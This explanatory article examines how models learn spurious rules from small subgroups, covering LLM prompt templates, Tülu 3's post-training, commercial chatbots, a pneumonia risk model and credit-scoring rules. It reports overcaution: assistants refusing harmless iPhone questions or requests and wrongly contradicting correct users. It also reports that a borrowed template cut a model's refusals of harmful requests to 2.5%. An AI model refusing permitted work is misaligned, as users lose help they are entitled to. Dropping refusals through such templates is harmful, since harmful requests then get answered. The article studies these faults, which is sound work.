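|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
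| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms reversed the meaning of the prompt but had almost no effect on accuracy as long as the template stayed the same. A template from another area cut accuracy by more than half, even though the prompt was still about the same fact. Accuracy fell similarly in the smaller models, from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%, so the larger model was no more robust. But accuracy was low when random words filled the templates, so the templates alone were not sufficient.

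This is a severe test because the prompts are vague. A person has a birthplace, a nationality and an occupation, and a prompt that mentions only an "association" does not specify which one to name. The template was often the only clue, so relying on it was the best strategy in training. The experiment shows that models can learn the correlation, but not how often they do so when the wording is clear.

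Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that presents many tasks in a fixed set of templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. After the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters was right 85% of the time on templates where it had answered correctly with the original wording, and 48% of the time on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

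These gaps are weaker evidence than the results from the constructed dataset. A model that fails on one wording will probably still fail when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason, so sorting the templates by success would produce some gap in any model that is sensitive to wording. Of the models tested, only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

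In a test on 1,000 harmful requests, adding a template from a kind of task that never involved refusals lowered OLMo 2's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. Templates from mathematics had mixed effects, and some raised the refusal rate.

These correlations are widespread within a subject area, unlike the planted associations. In the constructed dataset, each type of fact had about 1,270 examples on average, all with the same template. Some templates in real training data are less common. Two from the refusal experiments occurred only 87 and 54 times in their datasets, but nobody has tested whether those few occurrences caused the change in behaviour.

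### A few hundred prompts in an assistant's training data

Post-training data are a more likely source of rare natural rules. Developers assemble them from many small datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that if every example of a behaviour also shares an incidental trait, the model cannot separate the two. The lender had the same problem when "papers incomplete" and "lives in District 417" described the same eight applicants.

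In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such rules in Tülu 3, an assistant from the research institute Ai2, which released all of the assistant's training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts taught the assistant who had made it. From these, it learned an overly broad rule and sometimes answered that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. The data also contained several refusals to give technical details about the iPhone 13, apparently to teach the assistant to protect confidential information. Instead, it refused harmless questions about that phone.

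An assistant learned another rule from about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?" The correct response was that he did not. After training, the assistant also rejected true premises. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

To find the source of such errors, the team used a language model to describe each training prompt and response in ten short phrases. For a faulty answer, their tool retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts the features shared by the prompts for those responses. For the claim about Ai2, 212 of the 1,000 descriptions were of responses to prompts about who had created an AI model. Like a post-hoc explanation, this count only identifies a likely cause.

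For the questions about inventions, the researchers therefore trained new models with different numbers of the suspected examples. The models made fewer errors when the training data contained fewer rejections of false premises, or more correct answers about real inventions. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

Examples that contradicted the rule weakened it, whereas hundreds of thousands of unrelated prompts had not prevented it. This is the best evidence so far that contradiction matters. However, the 250 questions were only part of the cause. They belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the assistant to push back against users, and removing that set also made wrong rejections less common. It is therefore hard to determine what an implicit rule covers, because similar examples can reinforce it without meeting its exact conditions.

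When a correlation has exceptions in the training data, the proportion of examples that follow it matters as well as their number. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in 93% of the training examples for such problems. Murray and colleagues trained models on data with different proportions of examples containing the phrase, and models trained on higher proportions used it more often.

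Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the training data studied here. Every version, including the largest, learned three other accidental correlations, though the smallest followed them most consistently. The later stages of post-training, which reward good answers instead of supplying examples, strengthened some of the rules and weakened others.

Reward-based training can also introduce spurious rules, although the two examples here involve widespread patterns rather than rare ones. This training often uses a reward model to score answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that reward models can learn to favour irrelevant features such as length or style. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes experimental agents that could either search the web or run code. During training, factual questions contained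 a formatting cue and usually required a search. When the researchers added the cue to mathematics problems, the agents searched the web instead of running code.

### What is known about commercial models

The evidence about commercial models is less complete because outsiders cannot see their training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples needed also stays nearly constant as the dataset grows in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they added those examples themselves through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This shows that such a model can learn a rule from few examples, but not that it had already learned one from a few accidental examples in its original training data.

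Murray and colleagues searched for accidental rules in versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Their search tool combines random features, such as "the query is in Russian", into prompts and has another model score the responses for a particular fault. Features from the prompts with the worst responses appear more often in the next round. The faults included refusing harmless requests and wrongly contradicting the user.

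The search found several kinds of fault in every model. Of the 75 prompts it finally selected for wrong contradictions, 52% produced a clear error in Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. The search looks for prompts that cause errors, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. Rewording the prompts reduced the error rate only slightly, which suggests that the faults largely did not depend on the exact wording.

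Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It also always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers could not find a clear pattern in the wordings that triggered the error.

The behaviour resembles Tülu 3's rejection of real inventions, and a small set of training examples could have caused it. But without the training data, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the rule came from 200 prompts, 200,000 prompts or some other part of training.

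Such errors can also disappear in longer conversations. Tülu 3 wrongly rejected questions about real inventions less often when other questions and answers came first, even when those answers were themselves rejections. The Claude models made far fewer errors when given the long system prompts that Anthropic uses in its own products. A developer who tests a model only with those prompts could therefore miss a rule that appears when a customer uses the model without them.

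## The asthma rule in a pneumonia risk model

In a medical project of the 1990s, one of the researchers' models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule matched the records, but patients could have died if hospitals had used it to decide whom to admit. The researchers had both the data and doctors who could interpret them, unlike outsiders studying a commercial language model, who can see a faulty answer but not the data behind it.

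### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It has 46 features per patient, including age, medical history, laboratory results and X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and held out 4,352.

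Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that one of the models, a rule learner, produced the rule "a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia". When the team asked the project's doctors about it, they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

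As a hypothetical example, suppose that 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home and 9% would die with intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. If the records contain only asthma patients who received intensive care, a model will correctly learn their 9% death rate and rank their risk as below average. A hospital that sent 1,000 of these patients home because of that ranking should expect 250 deaths instead of 90.

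Asthma leads to faster care, which lowers the risk, so treatment is a step between the feature and the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that special treatment for asthma patients may be a missing confounder, but a confounder causes both the feature and the outcome, as the broker did in District 417, and intensive care does not cause asthma. The rule holds only while doctors treat asthma as dangerous, and it would become false if the model led them to stop.

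Whether the rule is an error depends on how it is used. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its future costs would want a model that predicts fewer deaths among asthma patients, because fewer of them die under existing care. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

None of the 46 features records treatment, so the dataset can't provide this answer or confirm the doctors' explanation. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana uses the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, so its records can't show the risk without aspirin. An experiment could measure the risk to untreated asthma patients, but withholding their care to get better data would be unethical.

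### Why the team rejected the more accurate network

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up one weighted contribution per feature, scored 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the neural network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

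The team nevertheless chose logistic regression. The rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to fix this fault, such as removing the asthma patients from the training data, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling all asthma patients as deaths. But they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that the less accurate rule learner had missed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

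Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see that model's asthma weight and change it from negative to zero or positive.

The claim about the network was an inference. The team could have tested it by running the network on each patient with and without asthma, as the lender did with District 417. They could have repeated this for all 46 features, but might still have missed a pattern that depends on several features together. Researchers disagree about whether such checks can replace a readable model.

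In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained new networks on the same 14,199 patients and approximated their predictions with readable curves. Their best network had an AUC of 0.82, lower than the 0.84 that logistic regression scored in the 2015 paper. The two studies may have split the patients differently, but the team that rejected the original network probably gave up little accuracy on this dataset.

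### Generalised additive models

The 2015 paper used a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalised additive model replaces each feature's weight with a curve. The version with pairwise interactions, GA2M for short, also includes functions of two features:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*p* is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds, which the paper calls a risk score. *β*₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which can be drawn as a heat map. Every function averages zero across the training patients, so positive values mean above-average risk and negative values mean below-average risk.

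The training procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees. After fitting the single-feature curves, it ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 functions. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

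| Model | AUC on 4,352 held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a form of boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the readable models were at least as accurate as the two opaque ones.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads its contribution to the risk score on the vertical axis. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. With a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, an 86-year-old with such a fever and otherwise average values has a score of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. Without the fever, the risk would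 be about 14%.

The curves can also reveal faults in the data. The heart rate curve looked odd because it was flat from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues found that the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered these rates normal and entered zero instead, as they had for 91% of patients.

### Chest pain, heart disease and other surprises

The additive model learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana later added heart disease to the list and, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), an obstructed airway. The suspected reason in each case is that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

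The original rule learner had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, so no one could have found these patterns by reading its rules. They may have been visible in the logistic regression model, if it had weights for those features. A readable model helps only if someone checks every part of it and knows enough medicine to recognize an unexpected pattern.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured the effects in pneumonia data from 1989. A history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. If these effects multiply, a patient with all three would have less than half the usual odds of death, and a predicted risk of about 5% instead of 11%. In the interview, Caruana describes a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked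 airway, for whom such a model would predict a low risk.

Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects do not depend on the type of model. This alone doesn't rule out chance, because different models trained on the same records could all learn the same chance pattern. Their better evidence comes from intensive care records that one hospital system collected over three decades. In all three versions of that dataset, patients with extremely high blood sodium, above 155 units, died less often than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In the newest version, which also records treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the levels where risk began to fall. The pneumonia data lack this kind of evidence.

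### A chance pattern in the same model

The age curve contains a pattern that probably does come from a small subgroup. Predicted risk drops sharply above the age of 100, as if a 105-year-old were safer than a 95-year-old. Very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting. They estimated the uncertainty by retraining the model on 100 random resamples of the patients, and the resulting error bars were wide enough for the true risk to be constant above 90. (Another possibility is that people who reach 100 have unusually robust genes.)

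More patients from the same hospitals would probably remove a drop above 100 that arose by chance, but they would make the asthma pattern more certain. The 2015 paper does not state how many patients had asthma. If there were 1,000, a 20% reduction in the odds would be about two standard errors from zero in a simple comparison that ignores the other features. With ten times as many patients, it would be about six standard errors from zero.

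The asthma rule would also pass a test on held-out data, because the asthma patients in that data had received the same special care. Data from another hospital would reveal the problem only if that hospital treated asthma patients differently.

### Deleting the feature or editing the term

Caruana argues that removing asthma from the data and retraining the model does not solve the problem. Other features can partly reveal who has asthma, and a retrained model can learn the same pattern through them. In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), he insists that developers must keep features like asthma in the model.

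Wheezing, for example, is one of the 46 features. Suppose that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 10% of the others, and that asthma changes the risk score by −0.22, a 20% reduction in the odds. If wheezing has no effect of its own, a model without the asthma feature would give wheezing a contribution of roughly −0.22 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.11. Half of the asthma effect would move to wheezing, where a doctor is less likely to recognise it. The model would also underestimate the risk for people who wheeze but don't have asthma, even if they never received special care.

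The alternative is to train with asthma included, so that its own term absorbs as much of the pattern as possible, and then edit that term. Caruana's 2022 slides describe this as letting the model "become as biased as it can be" before editing it. An editor can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other terms. Because every term averages zero, removing one does not change the average risk score.

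Correcting the asthma term may not remove the whole asthma effect from the model. When features overlap, training can split a pattern between their terms, so the wheezing term may already contain part of the effect. Patients with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still receive too low a risk if the editor corrected only the asthma term. The editor would also need to check any two-feature function that includes asthma. The 2015 paper warns that curves change when developers add or remove features and retrain, but it does not measure how much of the asthma effect would move to other terms.

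The right value for an edited term has to come from outside the data. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma patients as average risk on that term, but the doctors believed their risk without treatment was above average.

### Editing in practice

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing additive models on screen. The researchers built it and used it with a physician to repair the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero, which they call a conservative edit. They also smoothed a sudden rise in risk at age 87 and raised the risk for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients.

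The tool shows how each edit affects a sample of patients, here 5,000 chosen at random from the training data. Raising the curve above 100 affected 28 of them and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. An overall score is therefore almost as insensitive to an edit for a small group as it is to the original rule. The tool also compares the affected patients with the rest, and this comparison showed that they were disproportionately women. It saves every edit with the time and the reason, so that others can review or undo it.

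Another model predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis. Its predicted risk fell as blood pressure dropped to very low levels. Only 19 of 5,000 patients were in the lowest range, and many of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

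Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) tested a more systematic review in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They used explainable boosting machines, a common implementation of these additive models, to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on criteria for rejecting a function, inspected every function and removed the problematic ones. The final model used 67 features and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.665 for opaque boosted trees and 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 one-feature functions. Removing implausible functions therefore caused little or no measurable loss of accuracy. But the test used past records, which can contain the same treatment effects as the training data, so it can't show whether the physicians removed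 the right functions or whether patients would receive better care.

The team limited the model to 100 functions so that people could inspect it in a reasonable time. The second model in the 2015 paper, which predicted hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting a list that long by importance, but a rule based on a small subgroup may end up at the bottom. A term that lowers the risk score of four patients by three points has an average effect of less than 0.002 points across 14,199 patients. They also mention sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which would bring such a term to the top.

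Editing is also used outside medicine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) corrects learned curves in an earthquake engineering model to match known physics, without retraining the whole model.

Experts do not always agree on what needs correcting. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their tool on a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Of those five, two removed it anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. A third wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth kept it. One participant worried that anyone developing a model could now add whatever relationship they wanted.

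## Reading the rules of credit models before use

The additive model for pneumonia had 56 functions, few enough for a doctor to look at each one. Banks use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and can each contain tens of thousands of rules. *RuleExplorer* presents a tool for reading such models. Its developers designed the tool with eight specialists from banks and trading companies. The tool highlights rules that look out of place, so that someone can investigate them before the model is used for real decisions.

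### Why summaries drop suspicious rules

A common way to explain an ensemble is to replace it with a short list of rules that makes nearly the same predictions. Choosing rules for fidelity, the share of cases on which the list and the full model agree, favours rules that cover many cases. In the tool's credit example, a random forest of 200 trees learned 7,085 rules from about 518 applicants. A rule that covers one applicant can affect agreement on only one training case, or 0.2% of the total, and is unlikely to do even that because it contributes only one of the forest's 200 votes. Selecting rules only for fidelity therefore gives almost no reason to keep such a rule.

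The tool therefore also gives each rule an anomaly score. It starts by turning the rule's conditions into numbers. If 50% of applicants rent, 30% own their home and 20% live with relatives, the condition "rents or owns" becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0). A condition on a numerical feature becomes a lower and an upper limit on a scale from 0 to 1, so "income in the lowest 30%" becomes (0, 0.3). The tool then fits a logistic regression to all the rules, which learns to guess what a rule predicts from its conditions. If *p* is the probability that the regression gives to the rule's actual prediction, the anomaly score is

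1 − *p*.

Suppose that most rules about unemployed applicants with low incomes predict rejection. For a rule with these conditions, the regression might put the probability of approval at 5%. The rule's score is then 0.95 if it predicts approval and 0.05 if it predicts rejection.

To choose which rules to display, the tool looks for a set of at most 80 that minimises

disagreement with the full model − *λ* × total anomaly score of the chosen rules.

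If *λ* were zero, this would be an ordinary summary. The developers raise *λ* as long as fidelity falls by no more than 1%. A reader can sort the displayed rules by coverage, confidence or anomaly score. Selecting a rule brings up similar ones that the first screen left out, so the reader can still find every rule.

The developers compared their method with three others on the credit data, limiting each to 80 rules. RuleMatrix and HSR generate new, simpler rules that imitate the model, while node harvest selects existing rules.

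| Method | Fidelity on test cases | Average anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| *RuleExplorer* | 95.4% | 0.131 |
| RuleMatrix | 95.0% | 0.088 |
| Node harvest | 93.0% | 0.047 |
| HSR | 92.6% | 0.000 |

The higher anomaly score is unsurprising, since only this method optimises for it. The more useful result is that keeping the odd rules did not reduce fidelity. No other method had higher fidelity across six datasets and two types of ensemble.

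The score only compares rules with one another, so it does not measure whether a rule is spurious. A rule about a genuine exception would also score high, and a chance rule that points in the usual direction would score low. The score could easily miss the rule about District 417. With 1,000 equally common districts, the rule's only condition would become a list of 999 zeros and one value of 0.001, which gives the regression very little information. For features with thousands of categories, the developers suggest target encoding instead, which would make the rule look normal.

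### From an odd rule to a new model

The credit-card case study used 690 past applications, of which the bank had approved 307. An account manager with two years' experience read the rules, and a data scientist suggested causes and remedies. They trained the forest on three quarters of the applications and tested it on 500 cases, made up of the remaining quarter and synthetic applicants that a program had generated to resemble the real ones. They labelled the synthetic applicants themselves.

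The manager began with the rules that covered the most applicants. Most of these rules depended on whether the person had defaulted before, which seemed reasonable. But one rule had much lower confidence than others with similar coverage. It covered people whom the bank had approved even though they were unemployed, had no income or credit score, and had previously defaulted. The bank had rejected most similar applicants, so the manager changed these people's labels to "rejected" and the team retrained the model.

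Next, the manager sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule predicted approval for young, single, unemployed applicants with medium-to-low incomes. It covered only one training case, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The manager decided that the bank should have rejected this person and changed the label to match. But the applicant would have had to start work by the age of eight, so the recorded age or experience was probably wrong, and the original approval may have been right. Shrinkage would have weakened the rule without requiring anyone to decide which entry to correct.

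The second rule predicted approval for applicants with some debt, a low credit score and a driver's licence. The manager looked at the training cases covered by the rule and found that most of these applicants had no previous defaults and a reasonable income. The bank had approved 98.26% of all applicants with these two advantages. The manager concluded that the advantages were the reason for the approvals and that the licence was incidental.

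That comparison shows that sound finances were usually enough for approval, but not that the rule's own conditions were irrelevant. The manager would also have needed to check how the bank treated applicants who met the rule's conditions but had defaulted or had no income. If the bank had rejected them, the diagnosis would be much more secure.

To weaken the association, the data scientist generated more applicants and the manager checked that they were realistic. The two then examined the rest of the 20 most anomalous rules. Of the 20, they attributed two to wrong labels and 16 to spurious associations, and the paper gives no diagnosis for the other two. They corrected the labels, added more cases and retrained the model.

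| Version of the model | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 418 | 83.6% |
| After correcting labels under the common rule | 431 | 86.2% |
| After dealing with the anomalous rules | 443 | 88.6% |

The average anomaly score of the rules fell by about a tenth, from 0.0547 to 0.0493. A drop is to be expected after adding examples that contradict the most anomalous rules, whether or not those rules were spurious.

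The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. About 327 of the 500 test cases were synthetic, and the people who labelled them also decided which training labels to correct, so the new model may just agree with those people more often. The labels record approvals rather than repayments. Closer agreement could therefore be what a bank wants if the model is meant to apply its lending policy, but it would not show that the model had become better at predicting who repays. The study also lacks a comparison model trained with the same number of extra cases chosen at random, which would show how much the diagnoses contributed.

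A second case study, on share prices, had a more independent test. A trader trained boosted trees on 119,416 records from April 2020 to April 2023, producing 81,000 rules. Most rules for shares with small price movements predicted a stable price, but one predicted a rise if the company was a bank. The trader explained that banks had been growing during the training period, but the pattern did not hold in the test data from the following four months. Removing the industry feature raised accuracy for banks from 48.9% to 51.2%, and overall accuracy from 56.26% to 56.52%. The overall gain was only about 26 of 10,062 test cases.

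### Two short models of home-equity loans

Another approach is to train a model that is short enough to read in full. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit from IBM, demonstrates this with data from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score. The data describe homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their property, and the model predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

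The first model consists of just two rules, and predicts trouble if either applies:

- The applicant has a risk estimate of 75 or less (higher is better) and at most 17 satisfactory credit accounts.
- The applicant has a risk estimate of 72 or less and more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

The shorter model was right for 69.7% of test cases. A longer one, which adds up 36 weighted terms, was right for 72.6%, more than the neural network that the tutorial uses elsewhere. The longer model uses only 14 of the 23 available features, and a reader can plot its effect as one curve per feature, as with the pneumonia model.

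The two-rule model also has some protection against rules learned from small subgroups. The printed results match a program that minimises the error rate plus 0.001 for every rule and 0.001 for every condition. A new rule with one condition must therefore reduce the training error by more than 0.2 percentage points, or eight applicants in the lender's 4,000 records. A rule about four rejections in District 417 could not enter the model, and a rule about the broker's eight rejections would reduce the error by about as much as it added to the penalty. But the penalty would also exclude a genuine exception of the same size.

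FICO's data dictionary also specifies, for 18 of the 23 features, whether risk should rise or fall as the feature increases. For example, a larger number of satisfactory accounts should mean lower risk. A curve that goes the other way needs an explanation, as the asthma term did. This check works for quantities with a natural order but not for categories such as districts, because nobody can say in advance which district should be riskier.

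The tutorial notes that companies often use a model in a different region from the one where they trained it. It recommends examining the whole model first, because this may reveal overfitting or rules that would not generalise. However, none of the 23 features is a location, and the tutorial does not test either model in a new region. A lending expert could judge whether a threshold of 17 accounts sounds plausible, but the lender would need data on applicants from the new region to find out whether it works there.

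### Mileage, state and race

A reviewer who reads rules one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services AI Task Force*, Merrill (2019) described a used-car lender whose model associated high mileage with riskier loans, and borrowers from one state with slightly lower risk. Neither pattern seemed objectionable, but according to Merrill, the two signals together predicted that a borrower was African-American and made a refusal more likely.

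This is a vendor's account. Merrill was the chief executive of ZestFinance, which sells software for finding such problems, and the testimony includes no data on the lender, the state or the strength of the effect. But it is easy to construct a case in which two features reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose that state and mileage divide borrowers into four groups of equal size:

| Share of borrowers who are African-American | High mileage | Low mileage |
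|---|---|---|
| The particular state | 40% | 10% |
| Other states | 10% | 40% |

The share is 25% both among all borrowers with high mileage and among all borrowers from the state. Knowing either fact alone therefore reveals nothing about race, but knowing both changes the estimate to 40% or 10%.

Such a combination is a proxy. Unlike a chance rule about District 417, which makes wrong predictions for new applicants, a proxy can remain accurate. If mileage and state are linked to race in the whole population, they will also be linked to it among next year's borrowers. The model could pass every test of accuracy, and more data would make the pattern clearer. The objection is that the model treats people differently by race, even if its predictions are correct.

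The two problems therefore need different checks. The lender can detect the chance rule by testing it on new applicants from the district. To find the proxy, the lender has to compare the model's decisions across racial groups, which requires knowing or estimating each applicant's race. A rule can also have both faults. If the four applicants in District 417 belonged to an ethnic minority that is common there, the model would reject members of that minority because of four chance outcomes.

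### Readable models or separate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for important decisions, developers should build a readable model instead of using a post-hoc explanation method on one that is too complex to read.

Her main objection is that an explanation is a second model that only approximates the first. If it matched the first model everywhere, nobody would need the first. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even a much closer match gives little assurance about small subgroups. An explanation of the lender's model that left out District 417 would still match the model on 3,996 of the 4,000 applications, or 99.9%.

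An explanation of a model can also match the model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score based on those two features could have produced the same result. Developers who rely on such an approximation have to check both the approximation and the original model for faults.

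Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. Many people accept the problems of complex models because they assume these models are more accurate, which she calls a myth, at least for this kind of data. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates in data from one Florida county. Long questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

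The comparison with COMPAS has limits, since experts designed that score by hand and it may not show the best a complex model could do. Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid is more relevant to spurious rules. When her team predicted failures from a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The credit-card study followed the same cycle of reading, correcting and retraining, though with an ensemble that Rudin would probably not consider readable.

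Supporters of complex models reply that these models let lenders approve more loans. Merrill told Congress that lenders using ZestFinance's tools had approved 10% more credit card applications, 15% more car loans and 51% more personal loans without an increase in defaults. These figures also come from a vendor, and he compares machine learning with traditional credit scores, not with readable models trained on the same data. He agrees with Rudin that most explanation methods don't work, but makes an exception for his company's own.

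A stronger objection is that readable models are expensive to build, and Rudin concedes much of this. Finding the best short set of rules is computationally hard, and deciding what counts as readable takes expert knowledge. Many organisations have no one trained to do either. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, doing this work still costs less than using a flawed model. She also suggests that companies selling complex models should at least have to report how accurate a readable one would be. That would show buyers how much accuracy they gain from the complexity, but an average figure would reveal little about small subgroups.

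With a readable model, the lender would see the rule about District 417 directly, but would still have to investigate where it came from.

### How readers misjudge a rule

That investigation will happen only if someone recognises that the rule needs it. The film example from Kliegr and colleagues suggests that reviewers may instead trust a specific, high-confidence rule and overlook its low coverage. Training may not prevent this mistake, because psychologists who knew statistics also made it.

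People also tend to look for evidence that fits an idea instead of evidence that could refute it. Kliegr and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and learning whether each one obeyed it. The rule was that the numbers increase, but participants found it difficult to discover, probably because they proposed only sequences that fitted their first guess. Someone who suspects "add two each time" and tests 3, 5, 7 will hear "yes" under either rule, whereas a "yes" to 1, 2, 10 would show that the guess is wrong.

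Reviewers of a credit model can make the mistake of checking only the applicants a rule covers, whether they believe the rule or doubt it. A reviewer who believes it may stop because these applicants all confirm it, and one who doubts it, like the manager in the credit-card study, may stop after finding a better explanation for them. The useful cases are those that would come out differently if the reviewer were wrong, such as applicants from District 417 who did not use the broker.

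The review recommends a few remedies that would suit a lender. Software can require a minimum coverage before it displays a rule, although this would also hide the rules that most need attention. Showing counts instead of percentages, as in the film example, is safer. General techniques from other professions include group decisions, personal accountability and scheduled pauses for reflection. The researchers also warn that a reader can find a rule plausible without understanding it.

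### What the law requires

Applicants rarely see a lender's rules, but in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles them to know why a lender refused them. The act also forbids lenders to base decisions on characteristics such as race, sex or national origin. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the reasons for a refusal to be specific, so a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

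The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be the factors the lender actually used. The lender has to name a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, but does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the model itself. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except for those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems will have to check training data for errors, gaps and possible biases, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

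A lender can comply fully with the American duty and still give a reason that rests on a spurious rule. Suppose it tells an applicant, "We refused your application because of your place of residence." If the model used the district, the statement is true, because it describes how the model reached its decision, not whether people from the district are less likely to qualify. The other main American law on credit records, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people correct false information about themselves, but that does not help an applicant who does live in District 417.

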